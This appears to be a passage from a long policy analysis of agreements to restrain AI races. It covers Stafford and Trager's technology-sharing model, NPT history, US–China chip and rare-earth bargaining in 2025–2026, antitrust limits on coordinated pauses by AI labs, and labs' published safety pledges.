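In a footnote, Stafford and Trager mention that the leader could instead let the laggard use its AI systems remotely, without revealing how they work. Companies already sell this kind of access. The leader could cut it off at any time, and the laggard would learn less from it than from a shared design. Remote access would therefore probably work more like a payment of money than a transfer of technology, and it could fail for the same reason that money could.

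### What each side might hide

In the basic model each side sees everything the other does. Stafford and Trager relax this assumption in two extensions.

In one version of the model, the laggard can do research secretly while still receiving the leader's technology. It gains nothing from a secret discovery until it uses it openly, and if its research causes a failure, the leader finds out and the deal ends. Sometimes secret research is still worthwhile for the laggard, and the leader refuses to share anything because it expects this. But the deal can survive if transformative AI is far off, or if failures are likely or very damaging. Under some conditions, the laggard would keep its promise even if nobody could catch it, because it would rather take free technology than pay for its own research.

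*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a model of competing firms, shows how much a secret start might be worth. Suppose firms have agreed to develop AI at a fraction g of full speed, and one of them races for a time L before the others notice. It then has a lead of

L × (1 − g).

If the agreed pace is half of full speed and cheating takes six months to discover, a cheater running at full speed gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. Outside evaluators working inside the firm can shorten the time to discovery. Foreign evaluators would likewise help a leading state trust a laggard, if the laggard let them in.

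The other extension lets the leader hide its discoveries. The laggard can't demand one old discovery for each new one if it can't see the new ones, so the leader promises to share on fixed dates. This can work, but the leader may run out of discoveries to share if its research goes badly. Suppose it has a 20 percent chance of a discovery in each period and shares one discovery every five periods. About a third of those five-period intervals will pass without a new discovery. If the leader started two discoveries ahead, there is about a 3.5 percent chance that it will have nothing left to share on the third date. The laggard can't tell bad luck from cheating, so the race restarts even though nobody has cheated.

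Stafford and Trager add that a leader would struggle to profit from hidden advances, because selling a product reveals them. They also think a little cheating might help, since a laggard that can do some research on the side has less to fear from signing. But in each extension only one side lacks information, whereas two rival governments would both have something to hide. The results show only that a deal is possible for some parameter values, not that those values are common.

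### The Non-Proliferation Treaty as a test

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that many more countries could soon have nuclear weapons. Today nine do, although about 40 could build them. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, more than 190 countries have signed the NPT and only North Korea has left it. Stafford and Trager argue that the offer of civilian technology was an important reason for this success.

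The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty grew out of concern about weapons transfers, not out of a trade in technology. Nuclear Policy 101 (2021) explains that in the late 1950s experts worried mainly that the United States would transfer nuclear weapons to West Germany and other NATO allies. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) traces the breakthrough to an understanding, reached by Washington and Moscow between 1964 and 1966, that West Germany would not get its own nuclear weapons. By the end of 1966 the two had agreed that the treaty should ban transfers of weapons technology to countries that lacked it.

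Many of those countries then objected to a permanent division between nuclear powers and everyone else. The objectors included several countries that American intelligence had judged in 1958 to be capable of building a bomb within ten years. From the second half of 1967, the superpowers revised their draft to meet the objections. Article III now requires that inspections not hamper economic or technological development, and Article IV commits all parties to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses.

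The historian Dane Swango, whose 2014 article Stafford and Trager discuss, denies that this was a trade of civilian technology for restraint. In his account, the United States had not committed in 1968 to helping states that gave up nuclear weapons, and it was willing to help some that stayed outside the treaty. Yet he also writes that non-aligned states and the superpowers' allies would not accept an unequal treaty without something in exchange. Stafford and Trager use that point to argue that the promise was essential to winning support for the treaty, whatever Washington intended.

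Both claims can be true, but the model depends on the difference between a promise that persuades states to sign and a supply that only members receive and that stops if they cheat. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) and Fuhrmann's related work give some support to Swango. Fuhrmann examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found that suppliers mainly helped their allies, the enemies of their enemies and, if the suppliers were democracies, other democracies. But after India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, most large suppliers began to require recipients to join non-proliferation agreements. Research by Gibbons, cited by Stafford and Trager, finds that this persuaded some states to sign.

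Other states understood the bargain differently. The Carnegie Endowment (2000) quotes Lloyd Axworthy, a Canadian foreign minister, who described it as restraint by states without nuclear weapons in exchange for eventual disarmament by those that had them. The leader in the model makes no comparable promise to limit its own use of transformative AI. Many countries also had an ally's nuclear protection, which gave them a reason to do without the bomb even if no one sold them reactors.

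Stafford and Trager see the Goldilocks effect in this history. On their reading, the superpowers made concessions because some countries were close to a bomb, and most others signed because they were not too close. But the treaty offered the same help to countries that were nowhere near a bomb, though a leader in the model might have given them nothing. The nuclear powers also already had the bomb, so a country that broke its promise could only join them, whereas a laggard in the model might reach transformative AI before the leader. The NPT is therefore reasonable evidence that states will accept restraint partly in exchange for technology, but much weaker evidence that a leader would keep sharing with a rival that might overtake it.

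### When civilian help serves a weapons programme

India shows the danger of trading technology for restraint, because it learned from civilian help how to do more than its suppliers intended. In 1955 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and in 1956 the United States provided 21 tons of heavy water to run it. The Heritage Foundation's *Nuclear India and the Non-Proliferation Treaty* calls the reactor a turning point for India's nuclear ambitions, because its design was ideal for making weapons-grade plutonium. India had not broken the NPT, which didn't exist when these deals were made and which India never joined.

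Fuhrmann finds more broadly that even help that seems innocuous, such as training scientists or providing research reactors, makes a country more likely to seek nuclear weapons and to get them. Some of the causation may run the other way, since a government that already wants a bomb has a motive to ask for a reactor. Fuhrmann also finds that countries that join the NPT are less likely to start a weapons programme. Help given under a treaty with inspections may therefore be safer than help given without one, such as the help India received.

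The model accounts for part of this danger. Each shared discovery brings the laggard closer to transformative AI, but the leader is moving ahead at the same rate. A nuclear supplier has no such protection, because a country that builds a crude bomb is dangerous even if the supplier has far better ones. The same would be true in AI if an old model shared by the leader could help someone make a biological weapon, even if the leader stayed well ahead of its rival.

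### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Some nuclear technology is clearly more dangerous than the rest. To make a bomb, a country needs to enrich uranium or separate plutonium from used fuel, but it can run a power station without doing either if it buys the fuel. Even so, suppliers have found it hard to withhold the dangerous technology while selling the rest. In 2004, President George W. Bush proposed that the main suppliers stop selling enrichment and plutonium separation technology to countries that lacked it (Carnegie Endowment, 2017). The proposal failed, and the Obama administration tried to get individual partners to give up the technology instead.

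AI has no equally clear line. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes to stop dangerous research while keeping today's safe applications available, which requires telling the two apart. Stafford and Trager's deal instead requires distinguishing old discoveries from new ones. That is easier, but it may protect the leader less than it does in their model, where a state's chance of making a discovery doesn't depend on how much it knows. In practice, a laggard that receives last year's coding system can use it to do research faster if it breaks the deal. In the model in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), AI research is ten times as fast at the end of the most critical period as at the beginning, with the same computing power.

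The laggard may also get much of the technology without a deal. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that developers publish the weights (the numbers that make a trained model work) of many advanced models, and that researchers still move between leading laboratories and countries. In Gan's illustrative calibration, a follower six months behind gets 81 percent of its initial progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. Such a follower would gain little from a promise to share and lose little if the leader stopped sharing. The leader might agree to share more easily because it would lose less by doing so, but it would be offering something its rival could largely get anyway.

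Theft can also change the gap suddenly. In Stafford and Trager's example, if a laggard two discoveries behind stole one of them, it would be only one behind and would then prefer to race. If the leader had instead been three ahead, the theft of one discovery would cut its lead to two and could make it willing to share for the first time.

Even a constant gap may not stay safe, because computing power grows. In Gan's calibration, a follower would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. After both had paused for two years, the follower could close the same gap in only 5.74 months, because it would have far more chips. Stafford and Trager assume the chance of a discovery is the same in every period, so the laggard's threat does not grow this way in their model. If it did, a gap that was right when the two sides signed an agreement could soon become too small. The agreement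 might therefore have to limit the laggard's chips as well as its research.

Stafford and Trager treat research by private companies as the state's own if the state can control access to it. A government can block exports, but forcing a company to share its trade secrets with a foreign competitor would be much harder, and the company would expect compensation.

Finally, the AI race has more than two competitors. If each pair in the example behaved independently, a leader with rivals one, two and three discoveries behind could make a deal only with the middle one. The other two would race, and the leader would have less reason to share technology in exchange for restraint that did not make its victory certain. Having several suppliers would also be a problem, because a laggard that broke its promise to one leader could turn to another. Stafford and Trager say civilian nuclear assistance helped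 dissuade Egypt from building a bomb. Egypt has since bought its nuclear technology from Russia and China, and it has not accepted the IAEA's most stringent inspection agreement.

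## The United States and China: chips, minerals and AI risk

The United States and China have each cut off supplies that the other's industries need, and their leaders met three times between May and November 2026 to keep the dispute under control. Most of the bargaining has been about trade. The two governments have also begun to discuss the dangers of AI, with few concrete results so far.

### From chip controls to a truce

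*What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) dates the American controls to 2022, when Washington began to block exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Washington has since tightened the rules. As a result, American firms have lost customers and China can no longer legally buy the best hardware. In 2025 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that China's $50 billion AI market was "effectively closed to U.S. industry", according to The Korea Times (*Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, 2026).

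The two governments first held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised the misuse of AI by China and others, while the Chinese objected to the controls and rebuked Washington for its "restrictions and pressure" (Keaten and Chan 2024, *In first AI dialogue, US cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*). Any serious bargain over AI risk would probably have to address that complaint.

In December 2024 China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, which are used in semiconductors and defence systems. Observers widely saw the ban as retaliation for new American limits on chip technology, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). China produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium but 36 percent of its mined antimony, according to The Straits Times' *China extends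 pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). In Kohlberg and Neyman's analysis, a sole supplier loses most of its power once a second one appears, so the gallium ban should be a much stronger threat than the antimony ban.

The dispute grew in April 2025, when President Trump announced worldwide tariffs and China began to require licences for exports of seven rare-earth elements. The shortages that followed threatened factory production in the United States and Europe. TRT Global's *Trump* reports that American tariffs on Chinese goods reached 145 percent and Chinese tariffs on American goods 125 percent, until talks in Geneva in May cut them to 30 and 10 percent for 90 days. In October China widened its rare-earth controls. Later that month Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea.

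Under the truce, Trump lowered tariffs, and in return China promised to act against the chemicals used to make fentanyl, buy American soybeans again and pause its rare-earth controls. China also suspended its 2024 mineral ban for a year. The Straits Times credits China's mineral controls with helping to make Washington back down, while Trump said that tariffs had forced Beijing to negotiate. He also said that the rare-earth threat was "gone, completely gone", according to General, in *Trump again claims Xi told him China won’t act on Taiwan*. Since both sides gave something up, the truce doesn't show which side's threats had more effect.

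The threat remained. Each government had suspended measures it could easily bring back and kept those it considered most important for its security. China kept its general licensing rules and its ban on supplying American military users, and the United States kept its most advanced chips out of the negotiations. In September 2026 the White House was still trying to get rare-earth shipments back to "appropriate levels".

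### Chips that China did not want

The United States relaxed its rules on older chips. In early December 2025, Nvidia was lobbying to sell China the H200, a powerful chip but not its best. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was unsure that China would take it even if Washington agreed, according to Pakistan Today's *Chinese vice premier holds call with US treasury secretary, trade representative* (2025). The Trump administration soon approved the sales. Its conditions included that the US government receive a share of the revenue and that the supply of chips at home remain adequate.

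Huang's doubt was justified. In August 2026 Nvidia told American regulators that the Chinese government had restricted purchases of some H200 products. In November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, spoke of a "paucity of orders" from China, which he attributed to its efforts to build its own chips (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Permission to buy H200s was therefore a concession of little value to Beijing, so threatening to withdraw it would have given Washington little leverage.

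China still wanted the better chips. American law required a licence to sell them to any company with a Chinese parent, but exporters may not have applied the rule to subsidiaries outside China. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department confirmed that the rule covered those subsidiaries. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese firms may have had 18 months to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences, though American officials disagreed over whether the loophole had existed.

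### The summits in Beijing and Washington

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Xi called the new relationship one of constructive "strategic stability". Trump announced that China would buy American oil and 200 Boeing aircraft, but Beijing did not confirm either purchase at the time, according to Știrile ProTV's *Locul din China care l-a fascinat pe Donald Trump*. The visit's most lasting result was a Board of Trade, through which the two countries would negotiate tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction. They chose goods of little strategic importance, such as farm products and holiday decorations.

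The two governments' accounts differ even on when the board started. The White House said it began work in late September. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry dated the board's first meeting to 13 November.

When Xi came to Washington in September, the leaders extended the truce by two months, to 10 January 2027. They also agreed on their first joint arrangements for AI risk under Trump: a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", which is what the White House now calls AI, and a channel through which each government could tell the other about AI incidents. The White House fact sheet does not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), and it is unclear what notice each side would have to give (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super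 intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

The channel could still be useful. If an American AI system broke into a Chinese network by accident, Washington could explain before Beijing decided how to respond. But Fearon's point about private information applies, because a government that had ordered the break-in would also call it an accident. The channel would work better if the two sides agreed beforehand on evidence to exchange, such as records of what the system had done.

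Neither side promised to slow down. Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He said it was leading "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that some people put the lead at two years. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes his reason for not opening American AI work to China: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

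### The rule of 16 November

A Chinese company that cannot buy an advanced chip may still rent time on one in another country. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department announced a rule to restrict such rentals.

The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in China or certain other countries. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that the limit applies to linked data centres taken together, so a provider can't avoid it by dividing a customer's work among several sites. Officials will decide applications case by case. The rule also adds licence requirements for several countries that Washington suspects of passing chips on.

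According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the same rule formally withdrew regulations that the Trump administration had never enforced. The Biden administration had issued them in January 2025, and they would have required licences for exporting the weights of some advanced models. American policy thus concentrates on computing power, although a rival that obtained a model's weights could skip training it.

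China stood to lose the ability to rent chips it could not buy. BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute* reports that South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers also suspended some shipments to Chinese customers after the announcement. The United States risked the truce, as China's Commerce Ministry said the rule violated understandings between the two leaders and warned of countermeasures if Washington went ahead. The text of those understandings has not been published, so outsiders can't judge whether the rule broke them.

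Washington went ahead, and the rule took effect on 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen meeting. On 24 November China extended the suspension of its mineral ban to 27 January 2027 instead of letting the ban return. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, thought that new rare-earth controls would wreck the truce, so carrying out the threat would have harmed China greatly. Still, the warning was not necessarily empty. China renewed the suspension for only two months, when the previous one had lasted a year, so it can threaten to restore the ban again in January, when the tariff truce also runs out.

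The next day, the United States announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on China over excess manufacturing capacity. China asked for a return to dialogue and reserved the right to respond.

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Before the summit, Bessent said the dialogue would help prevent misunderstandings. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The side that is ahead in AI can share testing methods more easily than model designs, because the methods can reveal dangers in a rival's system without making it more capable. News reports from Shenzhen do not make clear whether the dialogue had a separate session or whether any exchange took place.

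The Chinese account of the leaders' meeting promised more cooperation on AI. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent said more specifically on 20 November that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that none of the written statements released after the talks included this agreement.

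On the same day, Trump announced that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. Claims that the leaders have already agreed on "minimum guardrails" are unconfirmed. Trump described only a plan, and he had told the summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. The leaders' next chance to work out the details was the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

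### Whether a leader far ahead will share

Trump's reason for not sharing resembles a prediction of Stafford and Trager's model. In their main example, a leader three or more discoveries ahead refuses to trade older technology for restraint, because it has little fear of losing.

The resemblance is weak evidence for the model. Trump's rule is that a leader never shares, but in the model a leader shares when it is two discoveries ahead. Nobody knows how many discoveries a year's lead represents. If it were only one, the model would also predict no deal, because the laggard would rather race. There is also no report that China offered to stop its research in return, so Trump was not refusing the bargain the model describes.

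American chip policy looks more like that bargain, since it lets China have older technology and withholds the newest. Trump said in November that he wanted to sell China only "older chips". But the United States asked for money in return rather than restraint, and China bought hardly any of the chips. In the model the laggard always benefits from old technology, but a real laggard may worry about relying on a supplier that can stop deliveries. Huang's main argument for selling chips to China is that sales would make China depend on American technology.

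Trump's change of tone on guardrails is harder to explain by the size of the lead. He had rejected brakes in September, and there was no sign by November that he thought China was catching up. He said instead that super intelligence "may be too super". He was also facing criticism over growing technology outages in the United States, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. In Stafford and Trager's model, even a leader far ahead would have more reason to make concessions in return for its rival's restraint if failures came to seem more damaging. Trump may have been moving in that direction, although announcing guardrails without any content required almost nothing of him.

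### Trade concessions and AI restraint

The table separates what the four meetings produced on trade from what they produced on AI risk.

| Meeting | Trade, chips and minerals | AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Busan, October 2025 | Lower US tariffs in exchange for action on fentanyl, soybean purchases and a pause in rare-earth controls | Nothing in the main reported terms |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A Board of Trade to negotiate tariff cuts | No specific commitment reported |
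| Washington, September 2026 | Truce extended to January 2027, more work on rare-earth supply | A dialogue and an incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | A plan for stable relations, with the chip rule left in force | A spoken agreement on human involvement in military decisions, and a promise of guardrails |

Neither side has yet traded restraint in AI development for anything. No reported term limits the size of a training run, the speed of research or the release of a model. The agreement on military decisions comes closest, but it limits how armies use AI, not how companies or governments develop it. Bessent said that competition for AI supremacy would continue.

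Even that agreement may change little, because a government that already planned to keep a person involved gives up nothing by promising to do so. An officer who approves every recommendation an AI system makes would also satisfy Bessent's wording. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research organisation in Washington, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. He feared that without clear limits, commanders under pressure would come to rely on its recommendations.

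A breach of a trade truce is also easier to detect and punish than a breach of an agreement to restrain AI research. China can see whether a tariff has fallen, the United States can count soybean shipments, and either can restore its own restrictions within weeks if the other cheats. Undetected AI research could give the side that cheated a lasting advantage, so restraint needs much better inspection than a trade truce does. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, suggested to Ng that the governments start with easier subjects such as farm trade to build trust. That could help them talk, but buying soybeans as promised is poor evidence that a government would keep a promise about secret research.

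The most obvious exchange would be relief from chip controls in return for limits on dangerous AI development. It would answer the objection China raised in Geneva in 2024 and give China something that only the United States and its partners can supply. But it would be hard to design, because the extra chips would help China break the limits later. Delivering the chips gradually, as in Stafford and Trager's deal, would reduce that danger.

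Congress may soon make the exchange harder. Its members have proposed laws that would let it block licences for chip sales to China, require chips to report their location and end the rental of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies abroad. *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion article in The Business Times, argues that such laws would stop a future president from trading the controls away. Schelling pointed out that giving up a choice strengthens a refusal, but a president who cannot lift the controls also cannot credibly offer to lift them in return for restraint.

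Xi has a similar difficulty judging American promises. Trump told him in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but Trump has about two years left in office. A friendly understanding between two presidents gives Beijing little protection against a later government, which is the type shift problem that Patell and Guest describe. Trump's administration is also divided. His commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, has favoured selling chips to China, while Bessent has been more hawkish.

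### Whether chip controls strengthen the American position

The best case for the controls is that China cannot yet replace what it has lost. Bessent thinks China's chips are "probably many years behind". Some Chinese commentary also treats the handicap as serious. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, cites an American report that tighter access to Nvidia chips and limits on distillation (training one model on another's output) could help widen the gap between the best Chinese and American models through 2027. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms expert, told the newspaper that the gap "could persist for quite some time" because large training clusters are expensive and China still lacks the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips.

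These statements deserve some weight, since a Chinese state newspaper has no obvious reason to exaggerate the effect of American controls. But they are forecasts, published less than two weeks after the rule on rented computing came into force, which was too soon for any effect on Chinese models to show.

Smuggling makes the controls less effective. Huang told senators on 3 December that computers containing restricted Nvidia chips were reaching China (Tom's Guide, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*). He denied that Nvidia had sold chips to anyone it expected to divert them. The smuggling also suggests that Chinese buyers do not yet see domestic chips as full substitutes, because otherwise they would have little reason to take the risk.

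Huang, by contrast, argues that a complete ban would push China to build up its own chip industry and leave the Chinese market to companies such as Huawei. He has an obvious financial interest in this argument. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in January that selling chips to China would itself boost Chinese industry. Amodei also has an interest, since his company competes with Chinese developers.

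Some evidence from 2026 suggests that Chinese chips are replacing foreign ones, though much of it comes from Chinese companies or state media. Chinese analysts say that chips from Huawei and Cambricon can already handle many inference tasks, which involve running a finished model rather than training a new one. Developers can run DeepSeek's V4-Pro model on several Huawei chips. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, reported that its monthly capacity grew about 10 percent in a year, from about 1.02 million to 1.12 million wafers, measured in eight-inch equivalents. That figure includes ordinary chips and does not show how many advanced AI chips SMIC can make.

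None of this proves that the controls caused the substitution. China restricted H200 purchases when the United States was willing to sell, so it evidently wanted a domestic industry even if that meant less computing power now. This weakens Huang's argument, because sales cannot make China dependent if Beijing limits what its companies buy. His supporters could answer that Beijing became this determined to build its own industry only after 2022, when it learned that Washington might cut it off. Both claims are plausible, and nobody can observe what China would have done without the controls.

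By December even the sales that Washington had approved were ending. Nvidia said it was no longer shipping the H200 and some other chips to China, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026). One Chinese analyst expected that a long halt would speed up China's move to domestic chips. If he is right, the controls can widen the American lead for a few years but leave the United States with less influence afterwards. Someone who expects transformative AI by 2028 has reason to value the early lead most, while someone who expects it in the 2040s should care more about what China will be able to make by then.

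The controls are also a weaker threat if China can replace the restricted chips with its own. In the earlier invented example, if domestic chips cut the laggard's loss from 20 to 10, it would equal the leader's loss, and the chip threat would add nothing to the leader's share. China's mineral threat would weaken in the same way if the United States found other suppliers, and Trump has said that his government is working with Japan, Australia and Britain to do so.

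A Chinese shift to domestic chips could also make a future limit on large training runs harder to verify. Nvidia now requires some overseas data centres to use software that confirms which chips they have and where those chips are. The software already covers more than 100,000 processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. It is meant to catch smugglers, but inspectors could use its records to check compliance with such a limit. Those records would cover a shrinking share of China's computing power as the country switched to its own chips, and inspectors would need Beijing's cooperation to count those chips.

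## Firms: pledges between rivals and pressure from governments

Unlike two rival governments, two American AI companies can rely on a court to enforce a contract, but a contract to slow AI development may be illegal. American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise to develop products more slowly looks much like a promise to produce less. A court would not enforce an illegal agreement and could punish the companies for making one.

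### What antitrust law allows

In mid-2026 Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause in AI development. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned that antitrust law might prevent it. Anthropic and OpenAI share this worry. According to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), Anthropic has urged regulators to explain what kinds of safety coordination they permit. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*.

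Judges have good reasons to be suspicious of pledges between rivals. Each new model costs more than the last, so companies would save a great deal of money by agreeing to build fewer. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reports that when the heads of four leading developers agreed in September that the race should slow, critics called it a cartel. A judge could not easily tell an agreement made for safety from one made for profit, since both might have the same terms.

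*Coordinated Pausing* describes four versions of a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and stop work if they find them:

- Each developer pauses voluntarily, under public pressure.
- Developers agree with each other on the conditions for a pause.
- A single auditor tests several developers' models, and all of them pause if any model fails.
- The law requires the tests and the pauses.

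A legal requirement carries the least antitrust risk, because a company that obeys a statute is not conspiring with its competitors. Voluntary pauses are also fairly safe if each company decides alone, but then no company can count on the others to pause too.

A public pledge that depends on what rivals do is harder to classify legally. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, after its chief executive used a call with analysts to set out terms for ending a price war with its main rival. A pledge about safety testing is much easier to defend than one about prices. Still, a company would be wise to consult a lawyer before announcing that it will delay its next model if a rival does the same.

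### One firm outside the pledge

A conditional pledge is a promise to do something provided that others do it too. It protects a company from having to hold back while its rivals race. But if the pledge requires every rival to join, a single refusal releases all the companies from it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that three firms each earn 30 when they all work at the same pace. A firm that races takes 9 in sales from each firm that holds back. It also adds a danger that costs every firm 4, including itself.

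| | Each firm that holds back gets | Each firm that races gets |
|---|---|---|
| All three hold back | 30 | – |
| One races | 17 | 44 |
| Two race | 4 | 31 |
| All three race | – | 18 |

Each of the three firms would get 30 if they all held back and 18 if they all raced. But suppose firm C sees no danger in racing and wrongly expects a race to bring it 5 in extra sales. It then expects 35 from racing, so it refuses to hold back. If A and B held back without it, they would get 17 each, slightly less than the 18 they would get by racing too. So they race, although both still see the danger.

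C's participation would matter less if racing were more dangerous. If each racing firm reduced everyone's payoff by 6 instead of 4, A and B would get 15 each by holding back while C raced, and only 12 each if all three raced. They would then gain from an agreement without C, as long as each could check that the other was keeping it. The same holds for any reduction above 4.5. A pledge that required every rival to join would still collapse, so in these cases A and B should make their promises conditional only on each other.

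The advantage of requiring everyone to join is that it can bring in a firm that fears the danger but hopes others will deal with it. If C sees the same danger as A and B, it gets 30 with the pledge and 18 without it, so it joins. If A and B instead promised to hold back whatever C did, C could get 44 by racing. The requirement does not work on a firm that doubts there is any danger.

### When sanctions help

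A government could fine or disqualify the firm outside the pledge. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) built a model in *To regulate or not* that helps show when such penalties would do good. Developers compete over many rounds to finish first and win a prize. They can pay for safety precautions or skip them. A developer that skips them works s times as fast, but has a probability p of a setback that destroys all its gains.

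In this evolutionary model, developers tend to copy whoever is doing well rather than work out the best strategy in advance, so successful behaviour spreads. Some developers follow a version of the conditional pledge, starting carefully and then doing whatever their rival did in the previous round. This gives little protection when the final prize is much larger than the income along the way, because a rival that is careless from the start gains a lead in the first round and keeps it.

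Two careless developers finish s times as soon as two careful ones, but each keeps its gains only with probability 1 − p. When the prize is all that matters, carelessness therefore pays developers better as a group if s × (1 − p) is above 1, which means if p is below

1 − 1/s.

Which behaviour spreads is a separate matter. Suppose a developer is equally likely to meet a careful or a careless rival. If it is careful, it gets half the prize against a careful rival and nothing against a careless one. If it is careless, it gets the whole prize or half of it, in each case multiplied by s × (1 − p). Care does better only if s × (1 − p) is below one third, which means if p is above

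1 − 1/(3s).

If carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the results are:

| Chance of a setback | Behaviour that spreads | Behaviour that pays developers more as a group | Effect of sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Careless | Careless | Hold back profitable work |
| 33% to 78% | Careless | Careful | Can help |
| Above 78% | Careful | Careful | Not needed |

Suppose a regulator catches and disqualifies a careless developer one time in three, and any rival still in the race takes the prize. If the chance of a setback is 50 percent, a catch rate just above one in three leads more developers to take care, and their average payoff rises by a third. If the chance of a setback is only 10 percent, a one-in-three catch rate changes nobody's behaviour and lowers the average payoff by 11 percent, because the regulator sometimes disqualifies everyone. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours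 in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reports a similar finding from later work, that sanctioning every unsafe developer can reduce welfare in a short race.

When the prize is further away, income along the way matters more, and so does the chance that others will discover a developer's carelessness. Han and colleagues conclude that a regulator should encourage risk in some long races.

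These results are a limited guide to regulation because the model defines welfare as the developers' average payoff, which leaves out the public. A 30 percent chance of disaster is acceptable in the table only because nobody outside the race gets hurt. If a disaster could also harm millions of other people, sanctions would be worthwhile at a much lower risk. A regulator would also need to know the risk and the speed advantage, and nobody can measure either for advanced AI. The model's most useful lesson is that a fine too small or too unlikely to change behaviour can leave everyone worse off.

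### Pledges on the record

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The charter's example of a typical trigger is a better-than-even chance that the project will succeed within two years. In the model of Armstrong and his co-authors, a developer with low enmity would have reason to keep this promise, since it would lose little if a rival won safely.

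The promise in OpenAI's charter has had no visible effect. In 2026 OpenAI told investors that its early spending on computing power gave it a critical edge over Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tells investors its infrastructure gives it an edge over Anthropic*. This doesn't break the charter, because OpenAI decides for itself which rivals share its values and how close they are to success, and it can say that nobody has met the conditions. The promise therefore gives rivals very little to rely on.

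Anthropic's first responsible scaling policy made a stronger promise, to pause development if the company thought its models were unsafe, whatever its rivals did. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told Transformer for *The end of voluntary pauses* that the company had hoped such commitments would lead to a treaty or legislation, which had not happened. He also argued that a company that stopped training advanced models while others continued would lose its credibility on the risks. Holden Karnofsky, who helped create the policy, said another reason was that the old commitments had created pressure for the company's own risk assessments to understate what models could do.

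Anthropic now promises to keep its original commitments only if it has a substantial lead over its rivals. This is roughly how the leader behaves in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a wider lead allows more safety. The condition may seldom be met, because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Amodei, the company's head.

One episode does fit the model. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably used up much of a several-month lead, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Outsiders have only Amodei's word for how long the lead was and why Anthropic gave it up.

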